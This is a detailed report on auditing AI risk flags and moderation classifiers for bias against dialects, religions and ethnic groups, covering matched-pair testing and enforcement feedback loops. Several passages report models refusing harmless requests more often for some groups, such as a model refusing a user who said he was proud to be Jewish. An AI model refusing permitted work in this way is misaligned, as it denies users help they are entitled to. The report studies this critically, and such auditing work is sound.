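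The classifier trained on the first collection wrongly marked 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the second collection made the same kind of mistake with its "abusive" label, at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%. It was also more lenient towards white-aligned English. It put 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that belonged in another category, including spam, under "none", compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

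These rates are accurate only if the crowdworkers' labels are correct. If the workers labeled harmless dialect tweets as offensive, a classifier that repeated their mistake would be scored as correct, and the real gap in false positives could be even larger.

Sap and colleagues tested whether the workers had misread the dialect by collecting ratings of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Each condition used different workers and gave every tweet five ratings. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat that as a clue to the author's race. The third was asked to consider the author's likely race directly. All three groups rated whether the tweet could offend anyone, with no scored as 0, maybe as 0.5 and yes as 1.

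For tweets in African American English, the average score fell from 0.55 to 0.44 both when workers knew the likely dialect and when they thought about race. Knowing the dialect lowered the share of outright "yes" answers from 42.5% to 33.1%, and thinking about race lowered it to 30.1%. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, thinking about race lowered the score from 0.33 to 0.25, but knowing the dialect made no significant difference.

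The workers may have understood the tweets better, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise. Three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment can't separate these two explanations because it had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive. It does show that the label depended on what the reader knew about the dialect. A reviewer at an AI provider who reads a flagged chat without that knowledge is in a similar position to the workers who saw only the tweet.

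Labels also depend on who assigns them. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. More conservative participants showed the same pattern. An auditor should ask for individual ratings as well as the final label, since a majority vote hides disagreements between annotators.

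Replacing the annotators with a language model probably won't solve this. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, had 19 models judge messages in both dialects. Eighteen of them labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points across all 19, and all 19 labelled them angry more often, by 15 points. The size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction was consistent, because there were only 20 pairs of messages and the dialect versions came from applying grammar rules rather than from native speakers. Törnberg warns that such labels can carry the bias into datasets built from them, and that comparing a small sample with human labels is unlikely to reveal it.

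### Reward models

Developers often tune a language model after its initial training with a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies by how likely people are to prefer them. This tuning affects risk flags if the provider uses the tuned model to judge conversations.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of replies where the better one was already known. When software converted the texts into African American English, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. A system that handles a dialect poorly can be too lenient as well as too harsh. For example, when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in standard English, one model scored a refusal above a reply that gave the PIN away, but it reversed that ranking when the dialect version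 left out the word "is".

It is less clear whether reward models score text lower because of the dialect itself. All 17 scored the standard version of a reply higher when software had produced the dialect version. For pairs written by people, six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher and two showed no significant difference. Most of those pairs came from a dataset that Harvey and colleagues criticise because the people who translated its tweets into standard English also made them more formal and often removed swear words. These changes should favour the standard versions, yet more models scored the dialect versions higher.

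Yang tested ten other reward models and found small dialect preferences that changed direction with the task. On average, the models scored standard English higher for algorithm problems and African American English higher for planning problems. The evidence for a general penalty is therefore weaker for reward models than for human labels, and a provider should test its own reward model instead of assuming it has the bias reported for others.

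### Keyword lists, languages and names

A keyword list is the easiest part of the system to inspect. The provider can count how often each entry triggers a flag, for which groups of users, and how often reviewers dismiss the flag. A list of designated terrorist organisations, for example, will flag people who write about them for a class or the news.

Newer systems can behave like a keyword list without containing one. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied three guardrails, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. The guardrails' agreement with the blocklist used for the C4 dataset ranged from 0.25 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some agreement is natural, because the blocklist targets sexual content, which a good guardrail should also catch.

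The differences between groups are harder to dismiss. Among sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged, the guardrail Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of those mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people. Another guardrail, Llama-Guard, had a larger gap, which a provider worried only about Arab users would have missed. It flagged 96% of sentences mentioning Central Americans and 7.5% of those mentioning people from Western Asia, a region that includes much of the Arab world.

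Two linguistics students would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. This isn't the error rate for all the flags, because the sample deliberately included extra cases where the systems disagreed, and the students were judging whether to remove text from training data.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that such systems respond to the form of a message when they should respond to what it does. They cite an earlier test in which four hate-speech detectors correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless swearing. They attribute this to training data that contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that Llama-Guard 3 still flags reclaimed uses of two slurs at high rates.

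The same researchers tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. In nine of the languages, more capable systems were better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording, but they stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a safety vendor, and the team hasn't yet tested whether a system focused on behaviour would do better. A system that barely recognises harm in a language may also raise few false flags in it, so a report that covers only false positives can make the system look fairest in the language it handles worst. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found a similar split between dialects in filters for image generators. One filter over-flagged harmless prompts in African American English, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed harmful ones.

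Names are more visible than dialect but may be a weaker signal. Törnberg put names associated with different ethnic groups into otherwise identical biographies. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was only 1.2 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for just one model. Black names raised the share of positive answers about whether to hire someone by 3 points, while African American English lowered it by about 30. An auditor who checked only names would have concluded that the models favoured Black applicants.

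Location can reveal a trait even when the text doesn't. A provider that raised the risk score for logins from a region with an armed conflict would raise it for nearly everyone who lives there or visits family there, many of whom may share a religion or ethnicity. It is unclear how far AI providers use such signals in their risk scores. An auditor with access can rescore the same accounts with a signal blanked out and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. The auditor should blank out related signals together, because removing the login country changes little if the system still has the time zone and language.

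### Rules that count hits on an account

Some rules act on an account only after several flags. OpenAI's planned pause after several automatically ended chats is one example. Waiting for repeated flags protects most harmless users from a single mistaken flag, but it can also turn a small gap between groups into a large one.

Suppose a system wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages in dialect A and 0.2% in dialect B, and each user sends 200 messages. In the first three rows of the table, these errors are independent of each other.

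| | Dialect A | Dialect B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Users with at least one hit | 18% | 33% | 1.8 |
| Users with three or more hits | 0.11% | 0.78% | 7 |
| Three or more, if all hits fall on a tenth of users | 3.2% | 7.6% | 2.4 |

In dialect A, the chance that a user gets no hits is 0.999 to the 200th power, or 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one. Getting at least three is much less likely, and when hits are rare, that chance grows roughly with the cube of the hit rate. Doubling the rate would then multiply the chance by almost eight, and the exact figure here is 6.9. The three-hit rule, which is meant to reduce mistakes, therefore turns a twofold gap between the dialects into a roughly sevenfold one.

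Real hits are unlikely to be independent, because someone who uses a misread phrase today will probably use it again tomorrow. In the last row, all the hits fall on a tenth of users in each dialect, and the system wrongly flags 1% of those users' messages in A and 2% in B. The averages over all users are the same as before, but the ratio between the shares of users wrongly caught in B and A drops from 7 to 2.4. Users in both dialects are still worse off, since the share wrongly caught rises from 0.11% to 3.2% in A and from 0.78% to 7.6% in B. In the extreme case, where a user's messages all trigger flags or none do, the rule catches 0.1% of users in A and 0.2% in B, the same twofold gap as for single messages.

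Dependence can also create a gap that doesn't show up in a message-level audit. Suppose the system wrongly flags 0.1% of messages in both groups, but the hits are spread evenly across users in one group and all fall on a tenth of users in the other, perhaps those who quote scripture every day. The three-hit rule then flags 0.11% of users in the first group and 3.2% in the second, a ratio of about 28 to 1. The provider has to run the rule on real accounts to find this gap, because multiplying the average error rate won't reveal it.

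Wrong hits also add up as a user sends more messages. A user in dialect A who sends 400 messages has about the same chance of three wrong hits as a user in dialect B who sends 200. If old hits never expire, heavy users in either group will eventually reach the limit without doing anything wrong.

### Past enforcement as training data

A provider that trains its next classifier on past bans and upheld flags has records only for the accounts it reviewed. If it treats all other accounts as harmless, the new classifier learns to predict which accounts the provider reviewed as well as which ones broke the rules.

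Suppose 1% of users break the rules in each of two groups of 100,000. Because of an earlier bias, reviewers check 2,000 randomly chosen accounts in group A and 4,000 in group B. They find about 20 violations in A and 40 in B, so B looks twice as likely to break the rules. If the provider then divides its next 6,000 reviews in proportion to recorded violations, B gets about 4,000 again. Each round seems to confirm that B needs more reviews, even though both groups break the rules at the same rate.

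The gap grows if the provider responds more strongly. Suppose it moves another 500 reviews from A to B every quarter because it finds more violations in B. It records 15 violations in A and 45 in B the next quarter, then 10 and 50 the quarter after. B now appears five times as dangerous as A, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

In this example, the provider can compare the groups by dividing violations by reviews, which gives one violation per 100 accounts in both. In practice, a provider reviews the accounts that its system scores highest, so this rate depends on how the system ranks people. The provider therefore needs a random sample from each group, judged by reviewers who don't know the accounts' scores or history. This sample will also show whether B breaks the rules more often.

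Random review exposes the private conversations of people whom nobody suspects, and it can't settle the question for rare dangers. If one user in 100,000 poses a risk, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 accounts per group to expect to find one true case in each. Random review works better for common violations, and for checking whether reviewers wrongly uphold more cases in one group than in another.

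## Testing a flag with matched text

A provider doesn't need to read anyone's conversations to test whether its classifier reacts to dialect. It can write a message, have someone put it into another dialect, and run both versions through the classifier. If the classifier keeps flagging one version and passing the other, the wording is the likely cause, because nothing else differs. The provider also knows which test messages are harmless because it wrote them, while it can never be certain about messages from real users.

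People outside the company can run a similar test, but they normally can't see the flags, only whether the chatbot answers. Most published experiments therefore measure refusals or the labels of moderation models that anyone can download or query. These experiments are more useful for learning how to run the test than for predicting what a provider would find.

### Writing the pairs

The auditor first picks one decision, such as the software's flag for threats of violence, and gets access to the system that makes it. Harvey and colleagues discuss auditing a copy of a chatbot, built on the same language model. The copy is quicker to query, but they warn that it may lack the original's guardrails, which are what the auditor of a risk flag wants to test.

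The auditor should write harmless messages that could be mistaken for harmful ones, such as furious complaints about a landlord, violent song lyrics, or questions about an attack in the news. If the system wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary messages, 2,000 of them will produce about two flags, which is too few to compare. The test measures how differently the system treats two versions of a text. Because the system will make far more mistakes on these difficult messages than on normal traffic, the auditor shouldn't present the test's error rates as the false positive rates of real users.

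The set also needs harmful messages. A classifier that gives every dialect message a lower risk score would look lenient on the harmless messages, and only the harmful ones would reveal that it misses threats. Results on one half can't replace results on the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones.

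The auditor then changes one thing, which for a stated identity can be a single word in a user's profile. Dialect is much harder to change, because grammar, vocabulary and spelling all change together. Harvey and colleagues consider text from real speakers the gold standard. Where that is unavailable, they suggest Multi-VALUE, a rule-based tool that inserts linguist-documented features from a database of 235 features across 51 varieties of English. They advise against having a language model write the dialect, because language models exaggerate its features.

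Artificial dialect may also understate the effects of real dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites earlier work in which dialect generated from standard English did this. The study therefore started from 17,479 real tweets, which a language model translated into standard English and then back into dialect. The second translation is a useful check. If a system labels the original and the back-translated version alike but the standard version differently, a translation error is a less likely explanation.

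Six language models gave the dialect and standard versions different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) in 15% to 53% of the pairs. Gemma 3, a Google model, gave both versions the same label in 85% of all pairs and in 87% of the pairs that passed the return-trip check and that native speakers found natural. Poor translation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of that model's disagreements.

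Native speakers should check every pair, or at least a large sample, to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing and whether each sounds natural. Three native speakers checked 2,000 examples from the tweet collection, and all three gave the same answer about meaning for 91.3% of them.

Annotators agree much less on whether a text is offensive, even within one community. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judge 300 posts containing slurs that some members of their communities have reclaimed and use with pride or affection. Agreement within each group was only between 0.06 and 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through AI research networks and given no training, so another panel might agree more. Still, an auditor can't assume that a few members of a group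 will settle what is harmless, so it is safer to report the disputed pairs separately.

Some systems give different answers to the same text on different runs, so the auditor should run a sample of identical texts twice to measure how much disagreement is random. Text in dialect also tends to have informal spelling, which may confuse a system whatever the dialect. To control for this, Harvey and colleagues made every version progressively messier, first removing capitals, then removing punctuation, then adding typos. In their audit, Amazon's shopping chatbot gave worse answers to prompts in several dialects, and typos widened the gap.

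### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an auditor runs 2,000 harmless pairs and gets these made-up results:

| | Standard version flagged | Standard version not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect version flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Dialect version not flagged | 25 | 1,875 | 1,900 |
| Total | 65 | 1,935 | 2,000 |

The system flagged 5% of the dialect versions and 3.25% of the standard ones, a gap of 1.75 percentage points. In 1,915 pairs it made the same decision on both versions, so those pairs can't show which version it treats more harshly. In the remaining 85 pairs, called discordant pairs, it flagged only one version.

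If dialect made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and about 42 or 43 would fall on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. It divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum:

(60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) = 1,225 / 85 = 14.4

The p-value is about 0.0001, so a split this uneven would almost never arise by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.85 to 2.65 points. An auditor who compared 100 flags with 65 as if they came from unrelated texts would get a p-value of about 0.005. The paired test is more sensitive because it compares each message with its matched version.

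In 25 pairs, only the standard version triggered the flag. A single pair in which only the dialect version triggered it therefore proves very little, because both the provider and its critics could find many examples to support their case among the 25 and the 60.

Small tests are easy to misread. With 200 pairs instead of 2,000, the auditor might see six dialect-only flags and two standard-only flags. *Not Safe for All*, the audit of image-generator filters, uses an exact version of McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs. Under that test, a split at least this uneven happens by chance about 29% of the time. A provider could then truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference, even though the system's bias had not changed. Publishing the confidence interval with the p-value makes this harder.

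On harmful messages, the auditor counts misses. Suppose that out of 1,000 threats, the system flags 90 only in their standard English version and 40 only in their dialect version. Its miss rate is then 5 percentage points higher for dialect. The same classifier would wrongly flag harmless dialect speakers more often and miss dangerous ones more often, so moving its threshold for everyone would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

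The arithmetic assumes that the pairs are independent. Twenty messages made from one template aren't twenty independent pieces of evidence, so the auditor should treat each template as the unit of analysis. Running many comparisons also produces false positives. Five dialects and four kinds of risk make 20 tests, and on average one of them will have a p-value below 0.05 even if the system is perfectly fair. The auditor should therefore choose the main comparisons in advance.

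### The paired tweets of 2024

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. According to Harvey and colleagues, the researchers gave five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and standard English versions of the same tweets, and asked the models to link the writers with adjectives, occupations and criminal sentences. The models associated the African American English tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality.

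Haq and Saldías point out that, in those results, the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the researchers named the race, but still judged the dialect harshly. This contrast was especially strong in the newer models, which had been trained with human feedback. An auditor who tested only stated race could have cleared all of these newer models.

However, the pairs came from the same dataset as most of the human-written pairs in the reward model tests, so the two versions also differ in formality and swearing. When Harvey and colleagues searched for common swear words, they found more in the original tweet than in its translation in over 10% of pairs. The models may have been reacting partly to swearing and informality. Harvey and colleagues conclude that auditors shouldn't use this dataset for such tests, but they didn't rerun the experiment with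 cleaner pairs, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain. The sentencing task was also hypothetical, and no AI provider asks its software to choose between life imprisonment and the death penalty on the basis of one tweet.

### When users say who they are

Haq and Saldías compared stated identity and dialect in one experiment. They took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked two small open models for a one-sentence response to each. In some versions, the user was a white, Black or Singaporean male sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity, and the instruction was in plain English or imitated a dialect. The white and Black profiles differed by a single word, so that comparison is the cleanest in the study.

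Replacing "White" with "Black" raised the probability that Gemma 3 would refuse by 7.5 percentage points. The other model, Qwen 3, never refused. Of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, only 38 declined on policy grounds. The others were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The unfinished sentence in the prompt seems a more likely cause of these evasions than any perceived risk, but a user who gets a worse answer because of one word has reason to complain in either case.

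The model gave 630 such evasions when the user stated a Black identity, 116 when the instruction imitated African American English, and 95 when it was in standard English with no stated identity. The researchers describe dialect as a way around the model's safeguards, but in these counts it led to fewer evasions only in comparison with a stated Black identity, not with standard English. The texts were also mild, and only the instruction was in dialect.

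*Framing the Narrative* (2026) also found that refusal rates varied with the user's stated identity. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 43% of political questions when the simulated user's biography said they were Indigenous, compared with 25% to 31% for every other race tested.

The pattern reverses when users ask for help breaking the law. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, used Chinese and American court judgments to write 5,747 requests, some asking for help with a crime and others for a false excuse afterwards. They added identities to the requests and measured how often a model gave no help, which they call the safety rate.

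In the American setting, GPT-4o and o3-mini, two older OpenAI models, were less safe when the user claimed to be Latin, African, Asian or Native American than when the user claimed to be white. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference were 2.7 to 6.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 to 5.4 points for o3-mini. Both models were also safer with religious users than with non-religious ones, by 2.2 to 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.9 to 4.4 points for o3-mini. The religious difference also appeared in the Chinese setting, but the difference between Han and minority users was not statistically significant.

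The 14,525 replies in the American comparison of race came from 2,905 requests, each repeated for five identities, but the researchers' chi-squared test treats all the replies as independent. Comparing the five versions of each request would probably have given narrower intervals.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may hold stereotypes about some groups, or that training to avoid prejudice may have made them too accommodating. DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to give illicit help to groups it treated as less warm or less competent in its written reasoning, which fits the stereotype explanation, at least for that model. A provider can't tell from either explanation whether its separate risk classifier would miss the same requests, because the classifier can flag a dangerous question even when the chatbot answers it.

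### When only the dialect changes

*Not Safe for All* comes closer to testing flags, because it examined filters that accept or block a prompt before it reaches an image generator. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to translate each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts into five dialects, then ran the originals and all 23,080 dialect versions through three filters.

The study also included a third version of each prompt, made by adding random typos to the standard text until a separate model judged it as far from the original as the dialect version. If a filter reacts only to unusual spelling, typos should affect it as much as dialect does.

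| Filter and prompts | Flagged in standard English | Flagged in African American English | Change from typos alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | 15.6% | 32.4% | 0.0 points |
| LatentGuard, harmless | 3.8% | 8.1% | +3.1 points |
| OpenAI moderation tool, harmless | 0.2% | 0.1% | +0.1 points |
| NSFW-T, harmful | 71.6% | 88.1% | −3.8 points |
| LatentGuard, harmful | 37.3% | 52.4% | −3.6 points |
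| OpenAI moderation tool, harmful | 30.0% | 26.9% | −1.2 points |

NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged twice as many harmless prompts when they were written in African American English, and typos explain none of that increase. It also caught more of the harmful prompts, so it behaved as if it had a lower threshold for the dialect. LatentGuard also flagged twice as many harmless prompts in dialect, but typos alone account for 3.1 of its 4.3 extra points. Without the typo control, an auditor would have blamed dialect for an increase that came mostly from odd spelling. OpenAI's tool caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in dialect, and typos explain about a third of that drop.

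Among the other dialects, NSFW-T flagged 43.8% of the harmless prompts in Chicano English and only 8.0% in Jamaican English. It flagged harmless prompts in Indian English about as often as those in standard English. An auditor who pooled all five dialects would have averaged a large penalty with an apparent advantage. A provider needs a separate set of pairs for each dialect that many of its users write in.

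No native speaker checked the prompts, so it is uncertain how well this audit reflects real speakers. The researchers had a second language model translate the dialect versions back into standard English, and automatic scoring showed little change in meaning or toxicity. But in one published pair, the dialect version adds that an "unmade bed" is "all messed up", and NSFW-T's score rises from 0.07 to 0.69. Some of the rise may come from the added words, and a native speaker might have asked for a closer translation.

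### When the text names a group or uses its words

A message can also mention a group without revealing anything about its author. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, examined how such mentions affect hate speech labels, using HateCheck, a public collection of test sentences. They selected 421 templates (325 hateful, 96 not) that exist in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four language models from Chinese companies labelled every version.

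The usual way of comparing groups made one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, look more biased against Black people than it did on matched text. Across all the harmless sentences in the collection, it wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 96 harmless templates with identical wording across groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, or three or four sentences, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which the collection includes only for some groups and which accounted for eight of the model's 13 false positives about Black people.

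So the model reacted mainly to particular words and only slightly, if at all, to the mention of Black people. To fix this, the provider would have to teach the system how people use those words. But whatever the cause, someone who greets a friend with a reclaimed word still has a harmless message flagged.

On the matched sentences, Tencent's Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. None of the models showed a reliable gap of this kind for Muslims.

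The models gave reasons for their labels. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it described the sentence as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but described the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group. These reasons may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but a human reviewer would read them.

Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women didn't shrink significantly. The definition left out immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Because omitting a group can have more effect than listing one, a provider that writes its policy into a model's instructions should rerun the matched pairs after each policy edit.

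Studies that don't use the same sentences for every group are harder to interpret. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people, the highest rates for any groups. In one exchange, a related model refused to respond to a user who had written about being proud to be Jewish. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found the highest refusal rates for Jews and Muslims in every model it tested, and the lowest for Taoists.

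Benchmarks contain different mixtures of text for different groups, so refusal rates can differ even when a model treats the groups identically. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts and 60% of harmful ones, whichever group they mention. If 20% of prompts about group A and 50% of prompts about group B are harmful, the model refuses 20% of all prompts about A and 35% of those about B. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same share of harmful prompts, which changed some rates by up to 2.2 points. The correction can't help if the harmless prompts about one group are more borderline than those about another, a problem that matched sentences avoid.

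Their study also suggests that automatic scoring is more reliable for harmless prompts than for harmful ones. Two language models judged the replies, and they agreed almost perfectly on how often each tested model refused harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on how often it complied with harmful ones (0.36). Results for harmful prompts may therefore partly depend on which judge the researchers use. A provider that tests its own flags avoids this problem, because its logs record whether the system flagged a message.

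Reclaimed words need a different kind of pair. Translating them into standard English removes what the auditor wants to test, so both texts should keep the word and only the situation should change, for example from a joke between friends to an insult aimed at a stranger. A good system should flag only the insult.

*Policy Over Purpose* compared the judgments of eight language models and moderation systems with those of community members on the 300 posts collected by Chance and colleagues. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Instructions that explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

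The systems may not be the only cause of this. The annotators' own agreement was lowest, at 0.06, for the slur aimed at Black people, and no system can match all the annotators when they disagree with each other. Judging a post is hard partly because a reader often can't tell who wrote it. Chance and colleagues found that the scores of Perspective API, an older moderation tool from Google, mostly fitted the annotators' answers better when the annotators imagined an author from outside the community. A provider's reviewer may be better able to judge because they see the rest of the conversation.

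### Why the results point in different directions

Gemma refused Black users more often, GPT-4o gave non-white users more help with crimes, one filter was harsher on African American English, and another was more lenient. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments changed different things. A stated identity names a group, and developers have trained models to be careful around such names. Dialect doesn't name a group, but it may affect the result because the system was trained on little of it or learned to associate it with offensive text. A reclaimed slur is a word that a moderation system is meant to detect. A system can handle one of these signals well and another badly, so a good result for stated identity is weak evidence of a good result for dialect.

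The outcomes also differ, because refusing a harmless question does the user a disservice, while refusing to help with a crime is what the developer wants. If a model became more cautious with one group on all requests, it would look biased against that group in a test that uses harmless questions and safer with it in a test that uses criminal requests.

Real messages often mix these signals, so a provider should test them separately to find which ones affect the flag, then together to measure their combined effect. It should also withhold some pairs from the engineers who adjust the classifier, because a classifier trained on the test sentences may pass the test and still misclassify other users who write in the same dialect.

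These experiments all measure refusals or labels on single texts, not decisions about accounts. In account decisions, rules that count flags and human reviewers' judgment can widen or narrow the gap.

To test those decisions, the provider can set up test accounts, use them to hold the same long conversations in two dialects, and send them through the whole process without telling reviewers which accounts are tests. This costs far more than running 2,000 pairs through a classifier, and each account yields only one result. A few hundred accounts could reveal a large gap in pauses or bans, but police referrals are so rare that a test of this size would probably not detect a difference in them.

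## Checking extremism flags for religion and ethnicity

Extremism flags are more likely than most risk flags to correlate with religion or ethnicity. A violent extremist may pray five times a day, despise the government and grieve for a dead fighter, but so may someone who is no danger to anyone. A provider that searches conversations for extremism will therefore often find religious and political speech.

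### Why these flags pick up beliefs

Very few people carry out attacks, so a provider has hardly any attackers' conversations and has to train its classifier on substitutes, such as propaganda, posts by members of banned groups, or chats that reviewers found alarming. Even real conversations are weak evidence of who will act. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cautions that using AI companions does not lead directly to violence, though badly safeguarded ones could raise the risk for people with severe mental health problems.

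Substitutes can make religious language look far more dangerous than it is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a phrase of mourning appears in half of the extremist texts in the training data and in 0.1% of the ordinary ones. The phrase is 500 times as common in the extremist texts, so the classifier learns to treat it as strong evidence of extremism. But if 20% of the harmless users in one religious community use the phrase, it is only 2.5 times as common among extremists as among these users, and the classifier overstates the evidence against them by a factor of 200.

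The overlap extends beyond Islam. Some evangelical Christians talk about spiritual warfare, many opponents of abortion call it murder, and Marxists look forward to a revolution.

Terrorism is also harder to define than a crime like burglary, because governments disagree about who is a terrorist and change their minds about it. A provider has to adopt a government's list or write its own, and either list reflects somebody's political judgment.

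### Plans to redirect users instead of reporting them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, to help users they flag as at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. ThroughLine matches each user with one of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (April 2026) describes a plan to do something similar for people who show violent extremist tendencies.

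ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, expects the tool to combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. Guidance would come from the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in 2019. In April the tool was in testing and had no release date, and it doesn't seem to have launched since. OpenAI confirmed only that it works with ThroughLine.

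Taylor argues for the tool on the grounds that when someone reveals a crisis and the chatbot shuts down the conversation, that person may be left without help, with nobody else aware of the crisis. That is a good reason to offer support before closing an account. But ThroughLine hadn't decided whether the tool might alert the authorities about dangerous users. If the tool did alert them, the provider would have to audit the flag as a way of identifying suspects rather than people who need support.

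Somebody also has to decide when a user shows extremist tendencies. The Christchurch Call Foundation has faced a similar problem with Elevate, its benchmark of how chatbots handle conversations that could lead to radicalisation. Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes the design. Researchers write opening messages based on real extremist activity online, and an expert panel checks that they are realistic. A simulated user then holds a long conversation with the chatbot, and judges score the chatbot's replies.

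The foundation has tested 11 chatbots this way. In some scenarios, the user looks for information, and the chatbot should notice the risk and perhaps decline. In others, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more extreme. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that people disagreed about where harm begins, both when the team wrote the criteria and when judges applied them. A chatbot fails a conversation if most judges fail it.

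Rice is right that avoiding the question would be worse. A provider should also record whether its reviewers disagree more about users of one religion than about other users. Elevate measures chatbots' replies, so it can't show which users a provider's software would flag.

### What Meta found in Arabic and Hebrew

The best evidence on real enforcement comes from social media. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. Meta, which owns both, commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022). BSR examined Meta's internal data and policies and spoke with staff and affected groups.

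BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and that it missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta's software also detected potential violations at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, which led to these differences in enforcement. BSR didn't publish error rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences were.

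BSR found no intentional bias, but it found several ways the system had produced bias unintentionally. Some Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. A contractor's employee also added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, and the block hid the hashtag from search results while police and worshippers were clashing there.

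Meta went on to build a Hebrew classifier. But after the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, it also lowered its threshold for hiding comments. Its software normally hid comments it rated at least 80% likely to be hostile. Meta lowered this to 40% for much of the Middle East and to 25% for the Palestinian territories. If these scores were accurate, three out of four comments that scored exactly 25% were harmless. Meta had a serious reason, which was to contain a surge of hateful comments, but it used location to decide whose harmless comments were more likely to be hidden.

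The word "shaheed" shows how a rule about one word can affect a whole religion. It is often translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers and many Muslims who speak other languages also use it for people who die in accidents, as victims of crime or while serving others. Meta used to remove posts that applied the word to anyone on its list of dangerous people, because it treated the word as praise. Meta told its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation, that "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase.

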